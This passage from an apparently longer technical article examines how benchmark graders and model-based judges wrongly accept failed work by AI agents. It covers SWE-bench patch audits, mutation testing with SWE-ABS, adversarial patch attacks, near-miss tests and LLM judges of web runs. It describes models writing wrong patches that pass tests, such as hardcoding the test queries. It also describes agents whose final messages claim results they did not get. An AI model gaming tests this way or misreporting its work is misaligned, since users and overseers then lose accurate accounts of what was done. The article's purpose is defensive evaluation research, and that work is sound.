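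METR recorded the main reason for each rejection. The agent's task was to resolve the issue, so by SWE-bench's own standard a passing patch is a false positive if it fails to do that or breaks other code, but not if it merely has poor style. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality.

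METR also checked whether the tests had rejected correct patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 rejected patches, covering 27 issues, and found correct work on only one issue. That supports the assumption behind the false-positive rates above, although METR didn't choose these patches at random.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

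## Writing wrong solutions on purpose to test a grader

An auditor can test a grader by writing wrong solutions on purpose, running the grader on them and counting how many pass. Re-testing agents' submissions reveals only mistakes that agents have already made, and someone has to work out which submissions are wrong. The idea of writing wrong solutions comes from mutation testing, which software developers have used since the 1970s to judge how good their tests are. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests. If the altered program, called a mutant, still passes, the tests can't detect that mistake.

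Suppose a task asks for a program that charges $5 for shipping on orders under $50 and nothing on orders of $50 or more. The grader tries an order of $20, which should cost $5 to ship, and an order of $80, which should ship free.

| Change to the correct program | Still correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Free only above $50 | no | pass |
| Free only from $60 | no | pass |
| Always charges $5 | no | fail |
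| Never charges | no | fail |
| Same rule, written the other way round | yes | pass |

The grader passes two of the four wrong programs. One more test, with an order of exactly $50, would reject both. The program in the last row is an equivalent mutant, meaning its code differs from the correct solution's but does the same thing, so the grader correctly passes it. An auditor who mistook it for a wrong program would report three false positives in five instead of two in four.

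The 50% does not estimate how often agents' wrong programs pass, because that depends on which mistakes agents make. If every agent that fails this task does so by always charging $5, which the grader catches, the grader's false-positive rate is zero. Measuring how often agents make each mistake requires real submissions. But mutants are available before any agent has tried the task, and they can include mistakes that only stronger agents would make.

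### How SWE-ABS strengthens a benchmark's tests

*SWE-ABS* applied this method to SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. One of the benchmark's tasks is to change how Django starts the command-line client of PostgreSQL, a database system, so that it uses Python's `subprocess.run` and passes the database password in an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the reference patch converts the password with `str()`. The benchmark's test uses only the password "secret", which is already text. It therefore accepted 25 patches that leave out the conversion and would stop with an error if the password were a number.

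The method has two stages, and OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the code in both. The first stage adds tests for code that the patch affects:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes more tests, including unusual cases.
2. It checks its own tests for details that another correct patch might not share, such as the exact wording of an error message or the order of results, and loosens them. Only tests that the reference patch passes stay in.
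3. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that influence the changed lines or depend on them.
4. A coverage tool lists which of these lines the tests never run, and GPT-5 writes tests that run them.

Running a line doesn't guarantee that a test will notice an error in it. The Django test runs the line that sets the password and still misses the fault. The second stage therefore uses mutants:

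1. GPT-5 writes patches that pass the original tests but get something related to the issue wrong. The Django reference patch without `str()` would be one.
2. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch.
3. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant fails them, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

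The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that SWE-bench had accepted from the 30 leading agents. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%). *SWE-ABS* calls these tasks "strengthened". The top agent, TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

The mutants themselves account for less than a quarter of the average fall in scores:

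| Tests used | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first set | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests written against mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

*SWE-ABS* describes its 251 tasks as a 25-fold improvement on UTBoost, but against the 26 that UTBoost itself reported, the improvement is about tenfold.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the method strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 tasks (64.7%). This sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed. The 500 Verified tasks were not filtered this way, and on any task that no agent passed, the new tests had no accepted patch to reject. The result therefore doesn't show that SWE-Bench Pro has weaker tests than Verified.

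### What the fall in the top score implies

TRAE scored 78.8% on SWE-bench, with patches accepted on 394 tasks and rejected on 106. The new tests rejected 83 of the 394 accepted patches, leaving 311. If the new tests are right and SWE-bench had rejected no correct patch, 189 of TRAE's attempts (106 + 83) were unsuccessful. The original grader passed 83 of those 189, a false-positive rate of 44%. The false discovery rate is much lower, at 21% (83 of 394).

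Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, originally in second place, fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but moved into first place. The same calculation gives it a false-positive rate of 35% (60 out of 173). The two agents' original scores were 1.4 points apart, but TRAE's wrong patches passed the tests more often. Across all 30 agents, the rate is 36% (2,184 out of 6,143).

These rates are far above the 13.5% implied by the PatchDiff audit, partly because that audit didn't count undecided patches as wrong, while *SWE-ABS* counts every patch that fails a new test. *SWE-ABS*'s summary of the issue in the Django example doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a cautious reviewer might have left those 25 patches undecided. The two audits also covered different agents.

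### Whether the new tests accept correct alternatives

GPT-5 saw the reference patch while writing tests, so it could have written tests that only that patch, or one very like it, would pass. Loosening the tests and trying them on equivalent mutants should have removed some of these. The researchers then inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 tasks whose tests were still tied to details of the reference patch, and corrected those tests before producing the main results.

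They also reported what happens without the new tests for those 53 tasks:

| | All new tests, after correction | Without the 53 tasks' new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks strengthened | 251 | 206 |
| Accepted patches rejected | 2,184 (19.8%) | 1,683 (15.2%) |
| Average fall in score | 14.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Implied false-positive rate, all agents | 36% | 30% |

Almost a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks whose tests had needed correcting. If those corrections were incomplete, the right-hand column is safer to use.

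*SWE-ABS* reports a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this figure is the share of tasks (53 of them) that had an overly strict test before correction. A false-negative rate would be the share of correct patches that the final tests reject. To estimate it, someone would have to judge whether each patch in a sample is correct without knowing the test results.

The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches to classify their faults, but had no category for correct patches. They attributed 47% to wrong logic and 35% to incomplete fixes, with smaller shares for problems such as wrong data types. Conference slides for *SWE-ABS* give different shares, 46% and 29%, and a kappa of 0.67 for agreement between the reviewers, so the boundaries between categories were not sharp.

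Occasional errors in the new tests would not lower TRAE's false-positive rate much. If the tests had wrongly rejected a fifth of its 83 overturned patches, the rate would still be about 38%.

### Searching for one wrong patch that passes

SWE-ABS uses wrong patches to write better tests. An auditor can also count the tasks on which an attacker gets a wrong patch accepted. In the first version of his audit, from June 2026, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that changed a program's behaviour but passed its tests. The model attacked 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks in up to three rounds, and in the later rounds it could read the logs of its failed attempts. It succeeded on 9 tasks in the first round and on 14 overall, which Rajan published as 28.5%. On R2E-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents, it succeeded on 4 of 16 tasks (25%), which Rajan called a lower bound because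 the model had only one attempt at each task.

Gupta and Joshi still quote the 28.5%, but Rajan has since lowered it to 22.4% because, on three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches behaved like the reference patch. The attacking model had tried to write wrong patches but had written correct ones, so the tests correctly passed them. Rajan couldn't repeat this check on R2E-Gym because he had not saved the patches.

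The SWE-bench figure falls further under stricter definitions of a wrong patch:

| What counts as a successful attack | Tasks (of 49) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any patch that passes | 14 | 28.6% |
| It also behaves differently from the reference patch | 11 | 22.4% |
| A reader also judged it to be a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| It differs on an input that the issue describes | 4 | 8.2% |

The attacker's knowledge affects the rate as much as the definition does. Claude Sonnet 5.5 later reached 57.8% on the same tasks when it could see 30 lines of the reference patch, but 32.0% without those lines. Even without them, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the reference patch, perhaps because the model had memorized the fix from its training data.

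Rajan also used Sonnet 5.5 to attack four newer benchmarks. The model generally made one attempt with the information an agent would have and another in which it could also see the tests. Rajan counted an attack as successful only if he could produce an additional check that the reference solution passed and the model's solution failed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks with a wrong solution that passed |
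|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

The attacks on SWE-Bench Pro V2 came after its maintainers had repaired it. One successful patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that blocked only the two arguments used in the tests. On 35 further tasks, the attacker had a passing patch that the extra checks couldn't show to be right or wrong, so the true share of weak tasks could be as high as 58% even without a stronger attacker. Attacks on the two command-line benchmarks succeeded less often, and only when the model had read the tests.

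### Why shares of tasks and shares of patches differ

Rajan's 22.4% is a share of tasks, while SWE-ABS's 19.78% is a share of passing patches, so the two can't be compared directly. If 30 agents pass a task and one of their patches is wrong, that adds one wrong patch out of 30 to SWE-ABS's figure, whereas a successful attack on the same task would add a whole task to Rajan's. On the tasks that SWE-ABS strengthened, the new tests rejected an average of nearly nine patches per task, but a share of tasks would be the same whether they had rejected one patch per task or all 30.

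Agents usually try to fix the bug, whereas the attacker looks for a way to pass the tests without fixing it. A task can have very weak tests even if no agent has submitted a wrong patch for it.

SWE-ABS's 50.2% is a share of tasks, but it still isn't directly comparable to Rajan's figure. It depends on what 30 agents happened to submit across the whole benchmark, while Rajan's depends on one attacker's attempts at 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

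The two measures can differ widely. On DeepSWE, the attack succeeded on 8.0% of tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of leading models' accepted patches as wrong. The accepted patches came from 103 tasks, apparently the 112 in the attack minus the nine on which it had succeeded. The 12 wrong patches came from eight of these tasks, so ordinary submissions exposed weak tests that the attacker had missed. Even on those eight tasks, the new tests rejected only 31 of the 437 accepted patches from all leaderboard models.

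To confirm that flagged tasks had weak tests, Rajan checked whether models scored unusually well on them in 134 sets of published results. Models scored 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks he first flagged than on other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap shrank to 7.6 points once he removed three mistaken flags. Flagging tasks at random produced a gap as large as the original gap 8% of the time. Later flags from the stronger attacker gave a bigger gap, mostly because it succeeded on tasks that were easy to pass anyway.

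### Near-misses and the Veritas gates

For many tasks, an auditor can make a wrong solution without a model by removing or damaging one part of a correct one. This near-miss is a harder test for a grader than an empty run because it still contains most of the evidence the grader checks for.

Zhang and colleagues needed trustworthy verdicts for *Veritas*, their study of automatically written graders, so they first tested the official graders with solutions of this kind:

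| Benchmark | Starting point | Damaged versions |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | an agent's run | the run without its last change to the database; an empty run |
| SWE-bench Verified | the reference patch | the patch without one of its added lines; an empty patch |
| Terminal-Bench and TB-Science | the files left by the reference script | the files after the script stops early, after nothing runs, or with one output file corrupted |

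For τ²-bench they also built sets of near-misses from the reference solutions. They then put the tasks through up to five checks, or gates, depending on the benchmark:

1. The official grader accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the solutions and rejects others.
3. If someone deletes one check from the grader, at least one solution gets a different verdict.
4. A person reviews every solution whose verdict is not the expected one.
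5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

The third gate applies mutation testing to the grader. If deleting a check changes no verdict, none of the verdicts on the test solutions depended on that check, so they cannot show whether the check works. The fourth gate is necessary because a damaged solution can still be correct, for example when the line removed from a patch only added a comment.

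Zhang and colleagues report that this work exposed defects in the official graders of six benchmarks. They certified only 89 of 146 τ²-bench tasks because the grader accepted an empty run or a near miss on the other 57, which include the disputed refusals. The same work also exposed the nine faulty Terminal-Bench and TB-Science tasks mentioned earlier.

Near-misses are also useful for testing graders of web agents. One MiniWeb task asks the agent to search a map for "coffee", set the minimum rating to four stars and open a particular café. An agent opened the right café without setting the rating, so a grader that checked only the final page would have passed it. In the MiniWeb audit, each grader wrongly passed six recordings of human attempts that ended just before the last required step.

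Pham-Dinh and colleagues report that their program-based graders were 98.9% accurate on 549 cases. That leaves about six errors, so essentially all of them came from the near-misses. The test could not have found correct recordings that these graders reject, because the researchers used only recordings that had already passed.

### A fluid simulator without a grid

Some wrong solutions skip the intended work entirely. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents rebuild engineering software from a written specification. One task calls for a program that simulates fluid flow. Such a program normally divides space into a grid and calculates the flow at each point. But the specification included exact formulas for the flows, so a 134-line program with no grid could get full marks by evaluating them.

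The grader also checked the divergence, which measures whether fluid is appearing or disappearing where it should not. It read this number from the program's own output, and the program always reported zero. The program failed at first, but only because one of its outputs had the wrong name. Renaming that output, without changing any calculation, produced a full pass.

An empty run would not have exposed this fault, because an agent that did nothing failed every task in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues recommend that graders recalculate such quantities from the submitted data instead of using the reported values. This would catch a false zero, but a program that copied the formulas could still produce a correct flow. To prevent that, the designers would have to test flows for which the specification gives no formula.

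The researchers logged 28 defects in their graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted wrong work. These counts may not reflect how common each kind of defect is. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model for the discrepancy, and a surprising failure is more likely than a pass to make someone check the grader.

Damaging correct outputs can reveal faults that a deliberate attack misses. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 TB-Science tasks and produced 780 altered versions by scaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or inserting missing values. Five graders each accepted a version that was clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it passed a file in which every location was missing. Another accepted a map with all its values multiplied by 1.34. An AI agent given up to an hour per task to get past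 the graders had found no way to do so on any of the 61 tasks it finished, including four of these five. The agent was looking for ways to avoid the work, whereas the altered outputs showed which parts of the answer the graders didn't check closely.

### Reading a task or executing a counterexample

Running wrong solutions requires a working copy of each task's environment. An automated auditor that reads tasks without running solutions can cover far more of them. Wang and colleagues (not the PatchDiff team) ran one on 34,285 tasks. It reads each task's instructions, tests and reference answer. In a second mode, it also reads records of agents' runs and the test results, which helps it find problems that appear only when the task is running.

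It reported major issues in 25.7% of tasks, but we can infer little about false positives from this figure. The category includes unclear instructions and missing software as well as faulty grading, and a "major" issue is one that makes the task impossible to solve. A grader that accepts wrong solutions makes a task easier, so it doesn't fit that definition well. When the researchers removed the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, average scores rose by nearly 10%, which suggests that most of the faults had been lowering agents' scores.

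To test the auditor, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that benchmark maintainers or other researchers had already identified:

| Benchmark | Known issues | Issues found | Total findings | Findings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 14 (67%) | 24 | 58% |
| BixBench | 24 | 15 (63%) | 28 | 50% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 10 (83%) | 27 | 41% |

Some of the auditor's correct findings went unmatched because the lists of known issues were incomplete. The researchers checked 11 of the unmatched findings on Terminal-Bench 2 by hand and judged eight to be correct. Telling correct findings from false alarms still requires checking each one.

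A counterexample that someone has executed is easier to check. If a wrong solution passes the grader but fails a new test that the reference solution passes, anyone with the environment can repeat the result. In Rajan's study, a language model read tests meant to catch particular wrong patches and endorsed 92 of them. Running those tests gave a clear result for 61, of which only 31 worked as the model had predicted. Another 16 let the wrong patch pass, and 14 rejected even the reference patch.

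Checking patches by running them can also go wrong. One of Rajan's scripts applied whatever parts of a patch would fit, discarded the rest and ran the tests, so it sometimes tested an incomplete patch. He now stops the run if any part fails to apply. Execution can prove that a Django patch fails on a numeric password, but a person still has to decide whether the task requires Django to accept one.

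It makes sense to look for suspect graders by reading their code, then confirm the flaws by running wrong solutions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a report, so far based only on reading the code, about WorkArena, a benchmark of tasks in workplace software. According to the report, WorkArena's grader for deleting a record would also accept the deletion of unrelated records. An auditor could check this by deleting the requested record and an unrelated one, then running the grader.

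## Measuring how often model-based judges accept failed runs

Many tasks on live websites leave nothing that a test can check, so benchmarks use a language model to judge the run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) tested the judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on public websites, on runs that people had labelled. The judge passed 45% of the failed runs in one set and 60% in another.

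### What a judge is given

Every judge receives the task, but the evidence that comes with it varies. Rosset and colleagues compared WebVoyager's judge with WebJudge, from the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, and with their own judge, the Universal Verifier:

| Judge | Usual model | Screenshots | Record of actions | Final message | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | all, or the last 30 | no | yes | no |
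| WebJudge | o4-mini | up to five that it rates relevant | yes | no | no |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | the most relevant for each criterion | yes | yes | yes |

WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final message, so false claims in that message can't mislead it, but it may accept a run in which the agent found the right information and reported it wrongly. WebVoyager's judge may accept false claims because it receives the final message without the list of actions that would support it.

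The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, from the task alone, because seeing the run might lead it to write criteria that the run happens to meet. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the few most relevant. It scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, since a difference may reveal a claim the agent invented. Finally, it looks for side effects that nobody requested and decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. One run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

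In one run, an agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performs. The agent opened the right paper, whose abstract reports a 2.8% improvement on a standard captioning score, but it gave 6.2% in its final message. The run looks complete unless the judge compares the two numbers.

### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106, with at least two people per run. The researchers also ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2 to separate the effect of each judge's design from the effect of its underlying model.

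| Judge and model | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

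The newer model made both older judges stricter. They accepted fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones, so the false-positive rate alone would overstate the improvement.

WebVoyager had reported a kappa of 0.70 between its judge and people on 300 tasks, much higher than the 0.31 and 0.13 that Rosset and colleagues measured. The model behind the judge, the agent and the labelling rules had all changed, so later users could learn little from the original validation about how well the judge would perform on their runs.

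The Universal Verifier's 1% false-positive rate may understate its error rate on new runs, because it was measured on the 140 runs used to develop the verifier. Its designer refined it over 32 experiments, guided by agreement with human labels. The sample is also small. The published percentages are consistent with 59 failed runs, and even zero errors in 59 would leave an upper confidence bound of about 5%.

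The published comparison for the 106 runs uses labels that the annotators gave after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. They had first labelled the runs without seeing these, and then changed about 17% of their judgements on whether the task had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. The published accuracy figures imply that the share of runs labelled successful fell from about 28% to 16%. On the first labels, the verifier's kappa with people was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on labels that the verifier had influenced.

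Some of the changes were clearly corrections. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters, and an annotator gave it credit, but the filtered results showed a cheaper car. The second labels may well be more accurate than the first, but they are no longer independent of the judge under test.

The older judges have high false-positive rates with either set of labels. If WebVoyager's judge on GPT-4o had passed every run whose label changed, its rate on the first labels would be about 53% instead of 60%. Under the same assumption, WebJudge's rate would be about 30% instead of 40%.

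### Benchmarks' own judges at a larger scale

People can label only a few hundred runs, so Rosset and colleagues next used the Universal Verifier as the reference for nearly 3,000. They compared it with the judges that three benchmarks supply, on runs by Fara-7B and by an agent built on GPT-5:

| Benchmark | Agent | Score from its own judge | Score from the Universal Verifier | False-positive rate of its own judge |
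|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 23% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 49% |

All the rates are above 20%, and WebVoyager's are the highest. But no person checked these runs, and the reference is a judge that rejected about a third of the successful runs in the human tests. Whenever it wrongly fails a run that the benchmark's judge passes, the run counts as a false positive for the benchmark's judge.

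The correction formula for imperfect graders can estimate the size of this effect. With the error rates from the 140 runs (1% false positives and 32% false negatives), Fara-7B's 37.9% on WebVoyager becomes a true success rate of (0.379 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.32), or 55.1%. WebVoyager's judge passed 74.6% of the runs. Even if it passed every success, the other 19.5 points must be failures, so it accepted at least 43% of the failed runs, which is well below 60% but still very lenient.

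For GPT-5 on WebVoyager, the formula gives a success rate above 100%, so the verifier must make different errors on GPT-5's runs than on Fara-7B's. Nobody has measured its errors on GPT-5's runs, and without that measurement the table can't show that judges are more lenient towards GPT-5. A stronger agent produces more real successes for the verifier to reject by mistake, which would raise the apparent false-positive rate even if the benchmark's judge treated both agents alike.

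### How the standard of success moves the rate

AgentRewardBench (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known set of human labels for this purpose. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, recording whether each run succeeded, had side effects or repeated the same actions. The experts agreed with each other on 89.3% of labels. No model-based judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts.

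Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-read 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's human annotators had labeled successful and that the agent had ended within its step limit. The expert considered 8 of them (27%) failures. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but it is the false discovery rate of the human labels.

In the published example, the agent had to open the item with a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot. This looks more like a detail the first labellers missed than a different standard for success. The eight cases may include both oversights and real disagreements about the standard. The estimate is also imprecise, with a range of about 12% to 46%, because it rests on one reader's review of 30 runs.

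For a judge with 70% precision, 70 of every 100 passes go to runs labelled successful. If 8 in 30 of those runs are failures under the stricter reading, only about 51 of the 100 passes are correct, and the false discovery rate rises from 30% to 49% even though the judge's verdicts haven't changed. Given the range for the re-reading, the new rate could be between 38% and 62%.

Designers also disagree about how to score a run when a website blocks the agent. Rosset and colleagues therefore label process and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall gets full marks for process, because it did what it could, but fails on outcome, because the user didn't get the product. On WebTailBench, the benchmark's own judge gave the GPT-5 agent 62.5%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 63.5% for process and 39.9% for outcome. The benchmark's score therefore looks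 about right as a measure of process but about 23 points too high as a measure of outcome.

Labelling the outcome still requires judgement about what users would tolerate. Under the guidelines, an agent can still pass if it rounds $5.95 to $6 or books a table through a different site than the user named, but it fails if it adds a warranty nobody asked for. Other researchers could reasonably set different limits, and a judge that followed those limits would score worse against these labels.

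### Twenty-seven judges on the same runs

For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 new runs instead of reusing runs and labels from other benchmarks. The runs covered websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and the agents were built on four families of models. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. An answer that the agent had not obtained or checked in the environment counted as a failure, even if it was correct. About 57% of the runs failed.

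Each of 27 judges then read the agent's reasoning and actions from every step, along with the last five screenshots. The researchers also reported on a harder subset of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. The failed runs in this subset have records that read like those of finished tasks.

| Judge | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs passed, hard subset | Successful runs rejected, hard subset |
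|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 8% | 32% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 19% | 35% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 3% | 55% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 0.2% | 98% | 1% |

Most judges leaned towards passing runs. Across all judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails three to one, and in two thirds of all errors the judge accepted an unfinished task. The best judges were more balanced, but judging the full set once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5.

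The researchers chose the hard subset from cases that had confused people, so its figures are not estimates for ordinary runs. They do show differences between judges that look similar on the full set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both about 88% accurate across all runs, but on the hard subset Claude passed 55% of the failed runs and Gemini passed 38%.

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the evidence to find out what the judges relied on:

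| Change to the evidence | Fall in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of final screenshots | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No written reasoning, actions kept | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning or actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |

Rerunning the same judge, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. The choice of screenshots had no effect beyond this noise, but the text had a clear effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, which would explain why they accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success.

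The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. Most of the loss in accuracy came from removing the actions, which record what the agent did, not just how it thought the run went. On websites, for instance, the text an agent typed may no longer be visible in the last few screenshots. A more direct test would change only the closing message of a failed run, from an admission of failure to a claim of success, so that any increase in the pass rate would come from the claim.

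A majority vote among the best three judges gained only about one percentage point over the best one, because the judges tended to fail on the same runs. Training had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained a small open model on nearly 100,000 judgements, keeping only runs on which strong judges agreed. The model's false-positive rate fell from 40% to 14%, while its false-negative rate rose from 1% to 13%. Filtering for agreement does not remove runs that the strong judges all got wrong.

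### Accepting and rejecting single criteria

Some tasks have too many parts to grade with a single verdict. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied 24 investment-banking tasks in which agents produce spreadsheets and presentations. Each task has a rubric of roughly a hundred criteria, and a judge marks each one as met or unmet. Two bankers independently checked all 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer then decided the final labels.

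The paper treats "unmet" as the result to detect, which reverses the usual names for the errors. Its false negatives are unmet criteria that the judge accepted, and its false positives are met criteria that the judge rejected. The table uses the usual names, with rates calculated from the paper's published counts. The second pair of columns covers personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages. All three judges ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

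| Judge | Unmet criteria accepted, banking | Met criteria rejected, banking | Unmet criteria accepted, assistant | Met criteria rejected, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 14% | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| Archipelago | 12% | 10% | 3% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 36% | 10% | 21% | 19% |

Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf, a grader that works like an agent, opening files and calling the environment's tools to judge each criterion. Archipelago instead reads text extracted from the changed files. It did nearly as well as Gandalf on spreadsheets, but on the assistant tasks it rejected half of the criteria that agents had met, perhaps because a list of changed files is poor evidence that an agent sent a message.

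On the banking tasks, Gandalf made about 226 wrong decisions per pass through the data, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections almost cancelled out. It marked 66.4% of criteria as met, when the true share was 66.3%. Agent-as-a-Judge marked 71.8% as met, 5.5 points above the true share. These shares ignore the rubrics' weights for each criterion.

Switching Gandalf's model from Gemini to GPT-6.1 Sol changed its mix of errors. It then accepted only about 3% of unmet criteria but rejected 16% of met ones, so it would have scored the same work at about 56%. The paper's main accuracy measure, F1, was 0.864 with Gemini and 0.849 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a difference within the margin of error. Someone who chose a judge by F1 alone could therefore end up with either a fair score or one that is ten points too low.

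Error rates per criterion also can't be used as error rates per run. Suppose a run must meet all 104 of a task's criteria to pass, about the median number in this set, and the judge wrongly rejects 7% of the criteria that are met. If its mistakes were independent, a perfect run would pass with probability 0.93¹⁰⁴, or about once in 2,000 attempts. That is one reason to use rubrics for partial scores, and to measure error rates again on whole runs if a single pass or fail is needed.

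### Checks before relying on a judge

Checking that a judge rejects empty runs is an easy first test. Judges can fail it, as WebArena's did when it accepted an empty reply where it should have required a statement that the task was impossible. The MiniWeb judge passed none of 183 empty runs, which puts the upper bound on that error at about 1.6%, but it passed six of the 182 runs that stopped just short of the end. Rejecting empty runs is therefore weak evidence that a judge will reject more convincing failures.

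The labelled set should contain many failures that look finished. Runs on which annotators first disagreed and runs that failed at the last step are good sources. In one run that Rosset and colleagues collected, an agent found the correct page of neighbourhood maps in Brooklyn and extracted their names, but never gave the list to the user. One annotator initially gave too much credit to work like this because the process looked right. The auditor should report results on these failures separately from results on a random sample of runs.

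The auditor should also have the judge grade each run several times, because its verdict can change between repeats. Averages can hide these changes, since those in opposite directions cancel out, but a training run uses each verdict individually. The false-positive rate is then the share of passes across all repeats of failed runs, and the share of runs with mixed verdicts is worth publishing beside it. Repeats also show how large a difference between two versions of a judge must be to count as an improvement. When Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier repeatedly with identical instructions, its agreement with people, measured by kappa, varied from 0.64 to 0.71, mostly because it wrote a new rubric each time.

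Evaluations of judges should report both error rates for each type of task. In the hard subset of *OSReward*, judges were least accurate on Windows and most accurate on phones, and they missed errors in reading the screen more often than errors in planning. On the banking tasks, Gandalf misjudged about 5% of the criteria on whether a number matches its source, about 15% of those that require tracing a value across files, and 16% of those on visual presentation. Even if a judge is accurate enough to check the figures in a presentation, a person may still need to review the charts.

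## Calculating what a false positive does to selection and training

Developers often let an agent retry a task until the grader passes an attempt, and then use that attempt. With a perfect grader, the agent would eventually complete any task it can sometimes do. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false positives limit accuracy no matter how many attempts the agent makes. When the same verdicts are used as training rewards, the damage also depends on which wrong runs pass.

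### The ceiling on retries

Take one task that the agent completes with probability p on each attempt, and a grader with false-positive rate f⁺ and false-negative rate f⁻. Each attempt has three possible results:

- a correct pass, with probability a = p(1 − f⁻);
- a wrong pass, with probability b = (1 − p)f⁺;
- a rejection, with probability 1 − a − b, after which the agent tries again.

The agent stops at the first pass. For it to submit correct work on attempt k, the grader must reject the first k − 1 attempts and then correctly pass the next one, which has probability (1 − a − b)ᵏ⁻¹ · a. Adding these probabilities over K attempts gives

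a / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᴷ].

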